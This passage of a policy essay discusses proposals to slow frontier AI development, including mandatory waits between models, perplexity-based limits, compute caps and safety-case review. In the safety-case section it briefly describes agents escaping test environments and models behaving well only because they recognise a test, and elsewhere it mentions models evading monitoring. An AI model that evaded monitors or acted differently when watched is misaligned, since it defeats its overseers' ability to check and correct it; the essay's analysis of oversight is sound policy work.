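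Amodei argues that a speed limit slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares it to the Cold War caps on missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but inspectors enforcing a speed limit would have to know what AI agents were doing inside a rival's data centres, where permitted and forbidden research look much alike. A full pause is harder to agree on but may be easier to check, because inspectors could at least switch chips off.

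### A wait before each model helps build the next

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a simple version of the speed limit. After finishing a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

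Suppose the next model would take 90 days to build with the current model's help. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the work takes 60 days. If researchers must wait 14 days before using the new model, they work at the old speed until then and need about 65 days in total, which is less than five days longer than without the wait.

If the new model instead makes research ten times as fast, the next model takes nine days without a wait, about 22 days with a 14-day wait, and 63 days with a 60-day wait. The rule therefore has little effect while AI speeds up research only a little, but it slows development severely if self-improvement takes off. Nobody has to decide when self-improvement has taken off, which is a considerable advantage over a rule with a trigger.

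A company could still secretly use the new model during the wait, so evaluators need to be able to see internal use. Rivals also need to follow the rule. In Gan's model, a similar rule that bound only the leader raised the global risk of catastrophe.

Shares in Anthropic, by then a public company, rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, Parekh noted, though AI stocks had fallen after the September endorsements of pacing. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that investors will abandon any company that slows down.

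### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would tie the stop to a measurement. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), he had already called for an industry slowdown in September, on the day OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he proposed a common measure for developers and published OpenAI's own scores, although these gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

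Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI shows the model some internal code kept out of training and records the probability the model assigns to each correct next token, a word or piece of a word. The logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln(probability), and a lower value means better predictions.

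GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At a loss of 0.99, the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37% (e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 (a probability of 47%) began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 (about 50%), but doesn't know what they will be.

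The essay's key paragraph proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet "a certain concrete milestone". Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. After reaching the milestone, developers would set another limit and another milestone.

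Pachocki hasn't proposed a number for the first limit, and Davidmanheim reports that several OpenAI employees said the company was not making a specific proposal. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of when new abilities will appear. The developers would write the standard and commit themselves to it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) found no outside checks in Pachocki's essay or in a later one by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

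Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

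The same problem looks even worse in OpenAI's history. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss could have let through most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

The second drawback Kaplan sees is that a company could easily make the measured loss worse without weakening the model. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

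Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose OpenAI's model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, for a total of 76. If Anthropic's model predicts the same passage equally well but splits it into 125 tokens, its average loss is 0.61, which appears to be far past 0.68. Measuring loss per character would correct for the different token counts, but each company also tests its models on its own code. An embedded evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret text.

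Pachocki allowed for "other measurements", so most of these objections apply to a limit on loss alone. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed perplexity as a natural thing to track and limit. Kaplan would also measure a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

A rule could also limit the effort companies put into improving their models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips and limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, research would slow to 55% of its previous speed.

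They think thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six points of total compute, a cheating company could use 26%, and its research would run at 63% of the old speed. It would gain something by cheating, but the rule would still work. Auditors would also have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing one that speeds up AI.

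### How a safety-case rule could slow development

Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to review safety cases for powerful models by the time they first use those models. Under a rule requiring a safety case, the developer would make a precise claim, for example that agents running on a new model can't leave their test environment unnoticed. The developer would then present its evidence, and outside reviewers would look for flaws in the argument. The developer couldn't use the model for the purpose covered by the claim until the reviewers accepted the argument.

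The rule contains no date, so the delay depends on how hard the claim is to support. Suppose reviewers want 95% confidence that an agent escapes in fewer than one trial in 1,000. The developer needs about 3,000 trials without an escape, which takes three days at 1,000 trials a day. If a more capable model could do far more damage, reviewers might demand a rate below one in 100,000. That would require about 300,000 trials without an escape, which would take 300 days at the same pace.

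More trials won't help if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The developer would then need another kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to inspect the model's reasoning. If nobody knew how to get that evidence, the guardrail would in effect halt that use, even though nobody had decided to halt it.

In a safety-case rule, the standard of proof matters as much as the review. METR's best guess in its October review of Anthropic's risk report was that catastrophe was unlikely, so Anthropic would have passed a rule that required only that judgment. It would have failed one that required it to rule out misalignment with confidence. Depending on the standard, such a rule could therefore require little more than paperwork or amount to a long moratorium, and companies would lobby hard over the standard.

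It also matters when the safety case is required. If it were required only before release, the company could still use the model internally, including to build the next one. A safety case required before training would have to rely on predictions about a model that doesn't exist yet.

### A threshold that Anthropic has already met

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models.

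This didn't require Anthropic to stop, because its policy treats the strictest protections as recommendations for the whole industry. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before the filing. The 14-day wait and the delay to its next model became public as voluntary measures 20 days later.

METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

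METR's estimate and Anthropic's filing can both be right, because progress can speed up more on well-specified tasks than it does overall. But they show how much room a company has in deciding when it has met a condition. If the policy had required a halt once Anthropic observed a large acceleration, the company could have argued in November that it hadn't yet seen one. A threshold based on expectations can give earlier warning, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

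They couldn't check much of the evidence either. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. That may be true, and it is a problem for any public trigger for a halt, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up research may also help rivals do the same. Embedded evaluators partly solve this because they can see the evidence and publish only their conclusion.

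Measurements also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and that capabilities are getting harder to measure. At that rate, task length grows to about 1.8 times its earlier value in the three months between a risk assessment and its review. A trigger would therefore have to include a safety margin, so companies would sometimes stop before they needed to.

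### The White House accord

The nearest thing to a common American framework is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the accord isn't specifically about AI that outperforms humans.

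On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

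None of these steps requires a company to slow down, sets a capability at which it must stop, or makes a release depend on an auditor's approval. A company that missed a deadline would break a promise to the president but would face no set penalty. No Chinese developer is among the six.

Still, a conditional halt needs auditors and shared standards, and the accord could supply both. Altman suggested this in a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, writing that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's goals. If the January standards required auditors to record each company's progress on a common measure, a later government could set a limit on that measure.

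### Who would write the rules, and who would check them?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products or innovation. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train better models for six months would take a similar form, though for a more benign purpose. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

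Altman thinks safety work needn't wait for an exemption. He is right about anything a company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators, monitoring its agents or adopting Anthropic's 14-day wait. But companies acting alone can't establish a common limit, because each will accept one only if the others do. Congress could solve this by imposing the limit, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

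Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to an exemption for a different reason. ABC News quoted his response to Amodei's essay, in which Gomez wrote that the rules for such an important technology can't be "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) similarly asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

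Cohere competes with these companies, but the dispute over perplexity supports Gomez's point. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that, without adjustment, would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit, and Anthropic's reply relied partly on its own internal index. Both may have chosen in good faith, but a public body that consulted smaller developers would be a better judge of which measure to use, if it had enough technical staff.

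Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution doubts the auditors' independence. Until companies settle their commitments and publish them, she told the Associated Press, outside auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Anthropic's redactions are an example of that control. But METR still published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, so access on a company's terms can still be useful. Auditors would be more independent if a regulator appointed them and the company couldn't dismiss them.

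ControlAI has a more fundamental objection, which is that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment, and must do so globally. It argues that a coalition of democracies trying to keep its lead would still have to cut corners, and whoever was losing would still have a reason to attack first. Amodei can reply that the top of his ladder is a global limit on development, and that evaluators and common standards help prepare for it.

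The reply works only if the global agreement is in place before companies reach the limit. Suppose American companies reached Pachocki's first limit in 2027 and needed a year to build better monitors. With a lead of about three months, they could expect a Chinese company to catch up within roughly six months, even if it had depended heavily on learning from them. They would then have to choose between breaking the agreement and watching someone else cross the limit. A written exit, like the one Finke proposes for when an outsider gets close to the frontier, could at least make that choice predictable. Everyone would also know in advance that, without China, the halt would probably end before the monitors were ready.
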